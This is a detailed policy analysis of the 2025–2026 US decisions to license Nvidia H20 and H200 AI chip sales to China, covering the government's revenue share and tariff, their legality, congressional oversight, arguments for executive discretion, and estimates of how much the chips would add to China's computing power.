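The payment gave the government a financial interest in approving licenses. On August 15 six Democratic senators wrote to Trump that the payment was in effect "a commission on a sale" of AI technology to the country's main competitor, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025). They asked him to say by August 22 whether he planned similar arrangements with other companies. They also asked who had taken part in the negotiation, who would assess the fee and where the money would go, according to Nextgov's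 *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025). Nvidia answered that the sales would not strengthen anyone's military and would help America win over the world's developers, Neowin's *Top Senate Democrats raise alarms about selling AI chips to China* reported.

Fifteen House Democrats argued in a letter of September 11 that if the chips posed an unacceptable risk, no percentage of sales could justify it (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). Conversely, if the H20 was as obsolete as Trump said, the government had no security reason to withhold a license, and Nvidia was paying only for permission. A defender of the deal could reply that most risks fall between these extremes and that revenue can be the deciding factor. Whether BIS may count revenue in favor of a license is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could legislate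 on the question, unless ECRA's ban on license fees already answers it.

### The H200

The December decision raised the government's share to 25% and applied it to a much stronger chip. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had tried to prevent it. On December 3, she and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey wrote to Lutnick that such decisions should come from a deliberate, fact-based process and not from "donor dinners at Mar-a-Lago" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They pointed out that the Justice Department had charged people the month before with trying to smuggle the same chips to China.

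After Trump's announcement, eight Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure" (Office of Sen. Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Shaheen, Coons, National Security Democrats Statement on President Trump's Decision*, 2025). Seven senators, led by Warren, then sent a letter asking whether Justice Department officials had taken part. They wrote that the Commerce Department seemed to be giving favors to the chief executives who were best at "wooing President Trump" (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision*).

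Most of these letters only asked for answers, but one invoked a legal power. ECRA requires the Commerce Department to give licensing records to the chair or the senior minority member of the responsible committees. On December 22, Meeks and Warren used this power to demand the H200 records by January 12, 2026, and a briefing before BIS approved any license, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). In November 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman, released files showing that BIS had approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies.

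### Whether the charges are legal

Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology made the fullest case against both charges in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). Dong relied on ECRA, Congress's power to tax, and the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a license. This applies to the 15% payment only if a share of revenue is a fee and the companies paid it in connection with their licenses. House Democrats quoted Trump's remark that he wanted Nvidia to pay "because I'm giving you a release", which is evidence for the second point. The administration could argue that the payments were private side agreements outside the licensing process. Kendler, a former export control official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that even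 then the legal authority would be "murky".

The administration gains little by denying that the payment is a fee, because the payment then looks like a tax, which only Congress can impose. The Supreme Court has distinguished charges that cover the cost of a government service from charges that raise general revenue, and fifteen percent of sales has no connection to what BIS spends reviewing an application. Dong argued that Congress had not authorized this tax.

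The Constitution's Export Clause goes further because it also binds Congress: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports that Congress had labeled a "user fee", as Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* recounts. Courts look at whether a charge depends on the quantity or value of the goods and whether it matches the services the exporter receives. The 15% payment fails both tests. But some cases suggest that the clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, a question the Supreme Court has not settled. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and the chips could go to China without entering the United States.

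The administration used a different mechanism for the H200. BIS's January 2026 rule requires the chips to go from Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them before they go on to China. Customs collects a 25% tariff on their value when they enter the United States. Trump's tariff proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, public agencies and almost any other domestic use.

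Routing the chips through the United States gives the administration an answer to each objection. Customs collects the money, so BIS charges nothing for the license. The Export Clause does not forbid taxes on imports. And Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed a president to charge fees under Section 232, and in February 2026, when it ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorize tariffs, it observed that Section 232 does authorize duties.

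It is much more doubtful whether this tariff adjusts imports. The commerce secretary had found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips. A tariff on chips that stay only for testing does little to reduce that dependence, and those chips would not enter the country if BIS did not require the tests. The Congressional Research Service observed that the administration might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law permits imposing tariffs to adjust imports. Defenders could answer that some chips for domestic use might still be subject to the tariff, and that a company could avoid it by making China-bound chips in the United States. The first answer is weak because the exemptions are so broad that the Service could not tell whether any domestic buyer would pay.

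The detour also weakens one of the administration's defenses. The H20 could go straight from Taiwan to China, so the administration could argue that it was not an American export. The H200 leaves from the United States, so Dong considered the Export Clause argument stronger against the tariff than against the 15% payment. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on steps closely tied to exporting, such as insurance for the voyage, and importing the H200 is a required step in sending it to China.

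Huang's testimony to lawmakers in December 2026 gave the critics more evidence. He said that Trump had first demanded 50% of H200 sales to China, that he himself had suggested 15%, and that he had accepted Trump's decision on 25%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). A rate negotiated with the company that will pay it looks like the price of a license and is hard to present as a measured response to a problem with imports.

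Meeks said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told investigators he had warned the company that there was no legal basis for paying the government directly, and that the administration devised the tariff afterward, according to the newsletter article *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026). "They were trying to do something illegal," Meeks told the news channel MS NOW (Palmer, 2026, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). If Meeks described the testimony correctly, it shows why the administration chose a tariff, but it does not settle whether the tariff is lawful, since a government may replace an illegal method with a legal one.

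No court is known to have ruled on either charge by early December 2026. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse their licenses. The libertarian Cato Institute considered the 15% payment probably unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

Dong was more hopeful. ECRA shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, but courts can still step in when an agency violates a clear and specific prohibition. She argued that many others could show an injury, including Nvidia's competitors, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, and American buyers whose chips arrive late or cost more. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that anyone had the right to sue. Montgomery (2026) reported in *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* that two Nvidia stockholders sued in Delaware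 in January 2026, but they asked only for company records about the payments.

### The precedent

The critics feared that one deal would lead to others, and on the American side it did. Within days of the August announcement, Bessent raised the possibility of similar arrangements with other companies, according to Reason (2025). In December Trump said that "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and others. A year later, Huang was asked about the even more powerful Blackwell chips and said Nvidia would "of course comply" with a 25% charge on those too.

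The evidence about China is more ambiguous. After the administration released the H20, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it. Khawam thought Beijing was probably protecting its own chipmakers and pressing for better American chips. By December Trump had offered the H200. The former officials had warned about this sequence in July, though it does not show that Beijing's pressure changed Trump's mind. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks had also predicted that allies would doubt American sincerity when asked to impose their own controls, but they named no ally that had refused.

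In August 2025 Moolenaar questioned the legal basis of the 15% payment and said that the country should not set a precedent that "incentivizes the Government to grant licenses", Axios reported. There is some evidence that approvals were rushed, but none that the money was the reason. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a November 2026 report in *The Information* that Kessler had pushed his staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The revenue was probably small at first. Kessler told the Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that H200 shipments were still "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026), and customs collects the tariff only on chips that arrive for testing.

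### Where the parties differed

Republicans and Democrats both doubted that the payments were legal, and both came to complain about how BIS made its decisions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports Teter's testimony that Kessler had sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. He testified that he had passed them for comment to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, the buyers the conditions were supposed to restrain. Several American agencies then conferred on a call, where Teter presented the companies' position at Kessler's request.

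The two parties drew different lessons from the transcribed interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. The Republicans' five takeaways concerned Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, its compliance with export rules and the role of the Chinese companies. They left out the 25% charge, Meeks's main subject when he spoke to the press. Republicans mostly blamed Nvidia and BIS, while Democrats blamed the president and suspected corruption. After the interview, Meeks stressed that the administration had solicited a donation for the White House ballroom and that Nvidia had given it shortly before the H200 approval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The timing is suggestive, but Meeks cited no testimony that the donation bought the approval. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's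 Nvidia Dealings* reported that the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees had opened their own inquiry in November into the administration's dealings with Nvidia.

Democrats also differed about the sales. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had signed the July and August letters. But in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025), he did not ask Trump to reverse the decision. He shared the administration's aim of having the world's developers build on American chips, but called its export policy "haphazard and transactional".

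## The case for the sales and for presidential discretion

The administration's defenders argued that selling China chips that are less advanced than the best ones serves American interests. They also argued that the president should be free to choose which chips to sell and when.

### Why sell to a rival

David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, wanted officials to ask about every proposed control, "does this help the American tech stack dominate the world?" The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and programming tools to models. Sacks feared that in five years developing countries would be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell quotes both remarks in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Howell also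 quotes Trump's warning in July 2025 that the greatest threat was to "forfeit the race and force our partners into a rival technology." That month Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI technology, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*.

The argument depends on developers' reliance on Nvidia's software. Most AI software for Nvidia's chips uses CUDA, the company's own programming tools, which Nvidia does not offer for Huawei's chips. A company that changes suppliers has to adapt and retest its code and retrain its engineers. Developers who stay with Nvidia also write more of the code that makes its chips attractive to others. If Chinese developers moved to Huawei in large numbers, they would build up similar code for its chips, which Huawei could offer to customers abroad. Nvidia could then lose customers in other countries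 as well as in China.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang made the case for the sales to Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in a closed-door meeting on December 3, 2025. Before his meetings at the Capitol, he said that offering Chinese buyers weaker chips would drive them away without slowing Beijing down (The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*). He also argued that restrictions speed up China's push for self-reliance, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*).

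Howell described a related danger he called "designing out." American export law applies to foreign products that contain enough American technology. If controls lead foreign companies to remove that technology, the United States loses both the sale and its power to control the product. Howell added that the controls cut chipmakers off from foreign revenue and capital and make them spend engineering effort on slower chips for export, which he called "innovation in reverse."

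Lutnick defended the sales by saying that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. If the chips sold to China are far enough below the best, the United States can gain customers there without giving up its lead.

### Whether the sales would create dependence

The biggest difficulty for this argument is that American sales can deny Huawei a protected market only if Beijing allows its companies to buy. After Trump allowed sales of the H20, Beijing instructed companies not to buy from Nvidia, which protects Huawei from competition just as an American ban does. Webull notes that even Huang's figure of zero reflected Chinese bans on foreign chips and stricter port checks as well as American controls.

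Huang could answer that the earlier American restrictions turned Beijing toward its own suppliers. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a government that wanted independence anyway and bought Nvidia's chips only while it had to. Later reports that Beijing had approved large purchases of the H200 suggest something in between, with China buying what it needs now while still protecting Huawei.

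The argument also depends on how much Huawei can make. Howell wrote that Chinese chipmakers were rapidly expanding and would soon compete with American companies worldwide. Moolenaar thought Huawei lacked the capacity to serve the customers Nvidia would lose. If he was right, blocking H200 sales would leave most of those customers without a replacement and slow China's AI development, but if Howell was right, most would buy from Huawei instead. Even if Moolenaar was right, Huawei could still benefit, because guaranteed customers would help it raise money and improve its software while it expanded.

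Smuggling is evidence for both sides. Chinese buyers who break the law to get Nvidia's chips must strongly prefer them, which supports the claim that developers are attached to Nvidia. But smuggling also suggests that many buyers do not switch to Huawei when they cannot buy Nvidia's chips legally.

Sacks wanted American companies to lead in every layer of the stack, but Moolenaar had pointed out that chips sold to Chinese AI companies strengthen the competitors of American model developers. Dario Amodei, who runs the American model developer Anthropic as chief executive, said the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei has a commercial interest in that position, as Huang has in his. Sacks's fear about developing countries is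 mainly a reason to sell chips to those countries. It supports sales to China only if keeping Huawei's home market small would also keep the company from competing abroad.

The claim about research money depends on supply. A sale to China adds to Nvidia's income only if the company could not have sold the same output elsewhere. The H20s left in stock after the April 2025 ban were a clear loss. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said he saw no shortage of chips. If he was right, sales to China would bring in extra money. By December 2026 chip factories and memory makers were struggling to meet demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In a shortage, Nvidia can sell its output to other customers, so Chinese orders add little unless those buyers pay more.

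### Why leave the choice to the president

One argument for executive discretion, the freedom that existing law gives the president and the Commerce Department to allow or refuse exports, is that they can change limits faster than Congress can. A fixed threshold can become too loose when companies design around it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20. It can also become too strict when Chinese factories catch up, because a ban then costs American companies sales without denying China anything. BIS took a year to close the gap the H800 used. If the original limits had been in a statute, Congress would have had to pass another law to close it.

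The executive can also undo its own mistakes quickly. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and severely limited chip exports to most of them. Companies had until May 15 to comply. According to CSIS, the Trump administration withdrew the rule before that date because it thought the rule would weaken American chipmakers. If Congress had enacted the same system, repealing it would have required another law.

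The satellite law that Congress passed in the defense act for fiscal year 1999 shows how long such a fix can take. Congress did not let the president return most commercial satellites to lighter controls until the defense act for fiscal year 2013. That act relaxed the rule for friendly countries but kept the ban on exporting the satellites to China, the limit lawmakers cared about most.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, wanted Congress to stay out of the matter that fall. Tiahrt (2026), *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, called for a defense bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. Sacks had made a similar objection to the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority. He called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei," which would fill orders while American companies dealt with paperwork. But BIS can create as much paperwork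 by regulation as Congress can by statute, so this objection applies to both.

The executive branch can act quickly, but it does not always do so. In April 2025, the House China committee recommended limits on remote access to chips. The Commerce Department finalized an AI export rule in November 2026, days after Huang resigned, according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster described a rule in force from November 19 that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The department therefore took about 19 months to act on a problem that lawmakers had already identified.

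A statute can include limits that change over time. The limit in Moolenaar's SCALE Act, for example, would rise as Chinese chips improve. Congress could also set minimum controls and let BIS impose stricter ones. The president could then still respond quickly to a new chip or a new way around the rules, but could not loosen controls below the minimum. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument against a law that prevents the president from tightening controls than against one that prevents him from loosening them.

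### Chips as a bargaining tool

Defenders of discretion need a different argument for the power to loosen controls, and they can base it on diplomacy. Bessent and Lutnick had both tied the H20 to the trade talks with China. A president can offer Beijing a chip only if he has the power to allow its sale. If a statute bans the sale, he has to ask Congress to approve his side of the bargain, and Beijing can't be sure that it will.

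Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea in October 2025. According to ABC News, Trump said afterward that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell. In December he approved sales of the H200 to China. The timing is consistent with a deal, but it does not show what, if anything, China gave in return.

Objectors had already asked what the United States was getting in return. The bargaining argument also has a problem, because a negotiator can refuse a concession more convincingly if the legislature has forbidden it. If Beijing knows that the president can release a better chip whenever he likes, it has a reason to keep asking for one. A law might therefore strengthen his position on the chips it covers, although it would stop him from trading them for something more valuable.

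The tool is also less useful when China does not want the chips, as happened with the H20. Beijing's later interest in the H200 is consistent with Khawam's view that China had been pressing for better chips.

### Accepting one argument without the other

In 2025, Moolenaar accepted much of the policy argument for the sales, but his SCALE Act would limit by law how powerful the chips sold to China could be. Warner also shared the administration's aim but disagreed with how it made decisions.

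Support for presidential discretion depends partly on who people expect to use it, because the same authority can block sales or allow them. The Biden administration used it to impose the 2022 controls by regulation, without a vote in Congress, and to keep powerful chips from China. Trump later used it to approve their sale. Someone who opposed every H200 sale could still prefer to leave the decision to BIS, perhaps because a future Congress might write a weaker limit that the executive could not easily tighten.

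The two arguments can conflict. Chinese companies will depend on Nvidia only if they expect to keep getting its chips. A company that watched the US government stop H20 sales and allow them again three months later has good reason to keep a second supplier, most obviously Huawei. Using chips as a bargaining tool makes the problem worse, because it requires the president to be willing to withdraw them.

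Calling the sales both an American gain and a concession to China also creates a tension. If the sales strengthen the American position, it is not obvious why Beijing should give up anything for them. Both claims can be true if China values computing power now and the United States values loyal customers later. Whether to sell then depends on which is worth more, and the president's freedom to make the trade does not answer that question.

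### Huang's position on legislation

At the Capitol in December 2025, Huang said that Nvidia supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first," Fortune (2025) reported. The GAIN AI Act would have legally required that American buyers get priority, but Huang called it "wise" that lawmakers were leaving the act out of the defense bill, according to the news digest Briefs.

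He declined Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI in June 2026. After he then dined privately with Republican senators, she asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill the chip bills, according to a statement on the committee's website. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip limits in the next defense bill.

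Huang finally testified in public before the committee on December 3, 2026, soon after his resignation and return. Asked about smuggling, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He and Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said the smuggling happened after other companies had built Nvidia's chips into computers and sold them, and that Nvidia itself had followed the law.

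Huang offered the senators support for tighter enforcement. In his prepared testimony, he wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and had developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggled chips. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that some customers and countries might not accept the technology (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). These measures address illegal shipments and would not reduce the number of chips Nvidia could sell to China under license.

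Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, thought export control bills from his Republican colleagues Dave McCormick, Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts belonged in the defense bill. He hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting some of them, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee*, a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026). Huang's prepared statement endorsed no bill. He wrote that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully, whatever the outcome. That commitment did not rule out lobbying against a bill before it passed, and Warren told the hearing that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill" provisions in the previous year's defense bill and had won.

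His principles had barely changed in a year. The statement again says that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. It also says that the world's AI should run on American technology, which is the broadest form of the dependence argument. His account of the risks had changed, however. He wrote that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

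Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang why he still supported selling some chips to China. Mollman and Feldman reported that Huang said older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government permits it, and that Britt called this "totally unacceptable." Banks, who has long pushed for stricter limits, said afterward that Huang knew chips had gone to China and "wants to sell more," according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

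Like Lutnick, Huang was comparing the chips with Nvidia's newest, whereas Moolenaar would compare them with China's best. By Huang and Lutnick's standard, each new generation of American chips makes the previous one a candidate for export, even if China's own chips have not improved.

The difference matters most for Blackwell, which Trump had kept off limits when he approved the H200. *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump played down the restrictions on exporting it two days before the hearing. On the day of the hearing, a White House spokesman said the most advanced chips must go to American innovators. The administration could keep that promise and still sell Blackwell to China once Nvidia had a more advanced chip.

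## How much the chips would add to China's computing power

Both sides' arguments depend on how many AI chips China can make. A large shipment of H200s would multiply the country's supply if Chinese factories make few chips. It would add proportionally much less if they make millions, and refusing it would mainly reduce Nvidia's sales. Published estimates of China's production vary widely, even within the Trump administration.

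### The estimates

Kessler gave Congress the lowest figure in June 2025, about 200,000 advanced Huawei chips that year. The House Select Committee on China treated this as an estimate, but the Bloomberg report it cited gave it as a maximum, "no more than" 200,000. The figure covers only Huawei's chips and doesn't measure their speed. According to Bloomberg's headline, the administration was arguing that export controls were keeping Huawei's output low.

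Khawam wrote that the volume cap in the January rule would let China buy chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of nearly 900,000 H200s. That was roughly twice the computing power of the chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The rule caps China's purchases of each chip at half of its American sales, so the estimate implies American sales equivalent to about 1.8 million H200s. Khawam did not show the calculation, and the 900,000 figure is the most the rule would allow, not a forecast of sales.

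The White House officials who favored selling the H200 cited a much higher estimate for 2026, "a few million" of Huawei's 910C chips, as a reason to relax export controls. Six months earlier, in June 2025, the administration had cited Huawei's low output as evidence that the controls worked. Both estimates could be right only if Huawei increased production more than tenfold in a year.

An estimate of what Huawei can sell may be well above an estimate of what Chinese factories can make, which could explain some of the gap. The House Select Committee on China traced nearly three million TSMC-made chips to Huawei's shell company. If those chips were processor dies, and each 910C needs two, Huawei could have assembled up to 1.5 million 910Cs without a Chinese factory making any of the processors. But the TSMC supply has ended, so Huawei cannot replenish that stock.

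### A common unit

Comparing these numbers requires an estimate of how a Huawei chip's performance compares with an H200's. The House China committee's 2026 report suggested that Huawei's 910C matches Nvidia's H100. If so, one 910C equals one H200 in processing performance, because the H100 and H200 use the same processor.

Comparing complete systems gives a lower value. Moolenaar accepted that Huawei's CloudMatrix, with 384 chips, outperforms Nvidia's NVL72, with 72 Blackwell chips. If each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H200s in 8-bit arithmetic, as the B300 is, then the NVL72 is worth about 180 H200s, and each Huawei chip is worth at least 180 ÷ 384, or about 0.47, of an H200. This minimum is rough because a system's speed also depends on how well its chips are connected.

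The same unit works for the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is 15% of the H200's 15,840. The committee's April 2025 report cited an estimate that Nvidia had made just over a million chips for the Chinese market in about a year, so a shipment of a million H20s is realistic:

1,000,000 H20s × 0.15 = about 150,000 H200-equivalents

200,000 Huawei chips × 1 = 200,000 H200-equivalents

150,000 ÷ 200,000 = 75%

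A million H20s would therefore have added about 75% to Huawei's 2025 output. If a Huawei chip is equivalent to only 0.47 of an H200, Huawei's output falls to 94,000 H200-equivalents, and the H20s would have added about 160% to it.

Memory bandwidth gives a very different result. The H20 has 83% of the H200's bandwidth, so a million H20s have the same total bandwidth as about 833,000 H200s. The shipment would have added more than 400% to the combined bandwidth of Huawei's chips, even if each had memory as fast as the H200's.

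### Why the H20 gets two such different scores

An H20 is 15% to 83% as fast as an H200, depending on how many calculations the chip does with each number it reads from memory.

When a model answers a single user, the chip reads each of the model's stored numbers and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. If each number takes up one byte (8 bits), that is two operations per byte read. An H20 can perform about 296 trillion 8-bit operations and read 4 trillion bytes per second, so it could perform about 74 operations for every byte it reads. An H200 could perform about 412. Because only two are needed, both processors are idle most of the time, and memory speed determines how fast the answer appears.

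Companies that run models avoid this waste by answering many users at once, so the chip reads each number once and uses it for every user. With up to 37 users, the H20 works at 83% of the H200's speed. At 37 users it does 74 operations per byte and its processor is fully busy, so adding users doesn't increase the work it does per second. The H200's work per second keeps rising until about 206 users. The H20 does about 31% as much work as the H200 at 100 users, and 15% at 206 or more. The 15% figure also applies to training, because a developer passes thousands of pieces of text through the model together.

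This calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip must also read from memory and which grows with the answer. Reasoning models write long answers, so with them the H20 stays close to the H200 at higher numbers of users. Accurate figures could therefore support both the H20's defenders, who could call it weak, and its critics, who could call it strong.

### What the H200 would add

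The H200 has no comparable weakness, so its effect depends mostly on how much China makes itself. The table shows how much two quantities of H200s would add to a year of Chinese production. The first is roughly the number BIS had approved for sale, according to files released in November 2026, and the second is roughly the most the cap would allow.

| Chinese production in a year (H200-equivalents) | Added by 580,000 H200s | Added by 900,000 H200s |
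|---|---|---|
| 200,000: Huawei's 2025 maximum, each chip equal to an H200 | 290% | 450% |
| 450,000: the 2026 output that Khawam's comparison implies | 129% | 200% |
| 1.4 million: three million 910Cs, each worth 0.47 of an H200 | 41% | 64% |
| 3 million: three million 910Cs, each equal to an H200 | 19% | 30% |

The objectors' case is strongest in the first two rows, where the H200s would more than double China's supply of new computing power. In the last row, which combines the highest estimates of Huawei's output and chip quality, the approved sales would add about a fifth. That is still sizable, but China would have most of what it needed without Nvidia. The number of chips Huawei can make matters more than their quality, because halving the quality roughly doubles the percentages, while the estimates of output differ by a factor of more than six.

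Counting smuggled chips makes the percentages smaller. Senators from both parties questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling at the hearing on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but the number of chips smuggled into China remains uncertain. If smugglers brought in, for illustration, 200,000 H200-class chips a year, China's supply without legal sales would be 650,000 rather than 450,000, and 900,000 legal H200s would add 138% instead of 200%. If buyers who could get chips legally also stopped buying smuggled ones, the net gain would be 700,000 chips, or 108%. Smuggling would have to be several times larger than this to make the legal sales unimportant.

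The percentages would also be lower if one compared the shipments with all the AI chips China already has, including the H20s and H800s it bought legally and Huawei's TSMC-made stock. That total is the better baseline for judging what China can do at a given moment, while one year's production is better for judging how fast it can expand.

Khawam also wrote that 900,000 H200-equivalents would be enough to train models as good as or better than the leading American ones of early 2026. For comparison, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which 900,000 chips with the same processor would supply in about three hours. But no company would have all 900,000 in one place, and most of the chips would probably spend much of their time running models for users.

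### Beijing's restrictions

None of these calculations allowed for the Chinese government refusing most of the chips. Beijing cited security concerns when it told companies in 2025 not to buy the H20. That September, according to Nvidia's quarterly report to investors (Nvidia, 2026), China's antitrust regulator also made a preliminary finding that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker products. American export controls required Nvidia to do so.

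Beijing hesitated over the much better H200 as well. According to Khawam, officials called emergency meetings after Trump's December announcement and told large technology companies to pause their orders. They later gave some companies conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips alongside the imported ones. By May 2026, BIS had cleared sales to more than 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing still had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

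By November several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Self-reliance or a negotiating tactic

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Khawam quotes, thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic." He reasoned that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chips would help them, so Beijing would turn the chips down only if it expected something better. Some history supports this view. China lobbied hard for access to more powerful chips during the Biden administration, and Trump offered the H200 five months after the United States released the H20. The antitrust complaint about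 weaker products also fits, since better chips would address it.

But after Trump offered the H200, Beijing restricted imports for most of the following year. If it had refused the H20 to get a better chip, one would expect it to have accepted the H200. Beijing may have been waiting for Blackwell, as a defender of McGuire's view could argue, but that explanation would fit its refusal of any chip as long as Nvidia had a better one.

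On the other reading, Beijing is protecting its own chip industry and accepts slower AI development as a result. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that China's determination to innovate independently would be "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia's chips. He described imports as a way to catch up. The requirement to buy domestic chips as well directly supports this reading, since it guarantees orders for companies such as Huawei. The requirement is harder to explain as a way of getting better terms from Washington.

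Khawam said Beijing was also reluctant because China would be paying a 25% tariff to its main adversary. But Nvidia said in its quarterly report that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so Nvidia was paying it. Beijing may still have disliked the arrangement.

AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis combined the two readings. He said China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips "while also getting the best possible chip in the meantime." This fits the record best, because Beijing let in enough H200s for the leading companies to use and kept most of the market for Chinese suppliers. It would have banned the chip if it had wanted only self-reliance, or admitted all of them if it had wanted only computing power. The leading companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, so Beijing gave up less by refusing imports.

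### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia's financial reports show that little of the licensed trade took place. The table covers quarters for which the company's reports or executives gave a figure.

| Quarter ending | Chip | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | H20, before the license requirement | $4.6 billion |
| July 27, 2025 | H20 | None |
| October 26, 2025 | H20, under license | About $50 million |
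| July 26, 2026 | H200, under license | Less than $0.9 billion |
| October 25, 2026 | H200 and related Hopper products, under license | $2.4 billion |

The first figure comes from Nvidia's results for that quarter and includes only sales made before the license requirement stopped them. In August 2025, with licenses being issued, Nvidia estimated that it could ship another $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune (2025) reported. In November, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). By then Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20s, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025),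 which is 2.5% of the low end of the August estimate.

H200 sales also began slowly. The United States granted the first licenses in February 2026, for what Nvidia called small amounts. The company then took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need, and by August it had shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allowed. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in data center revenue.

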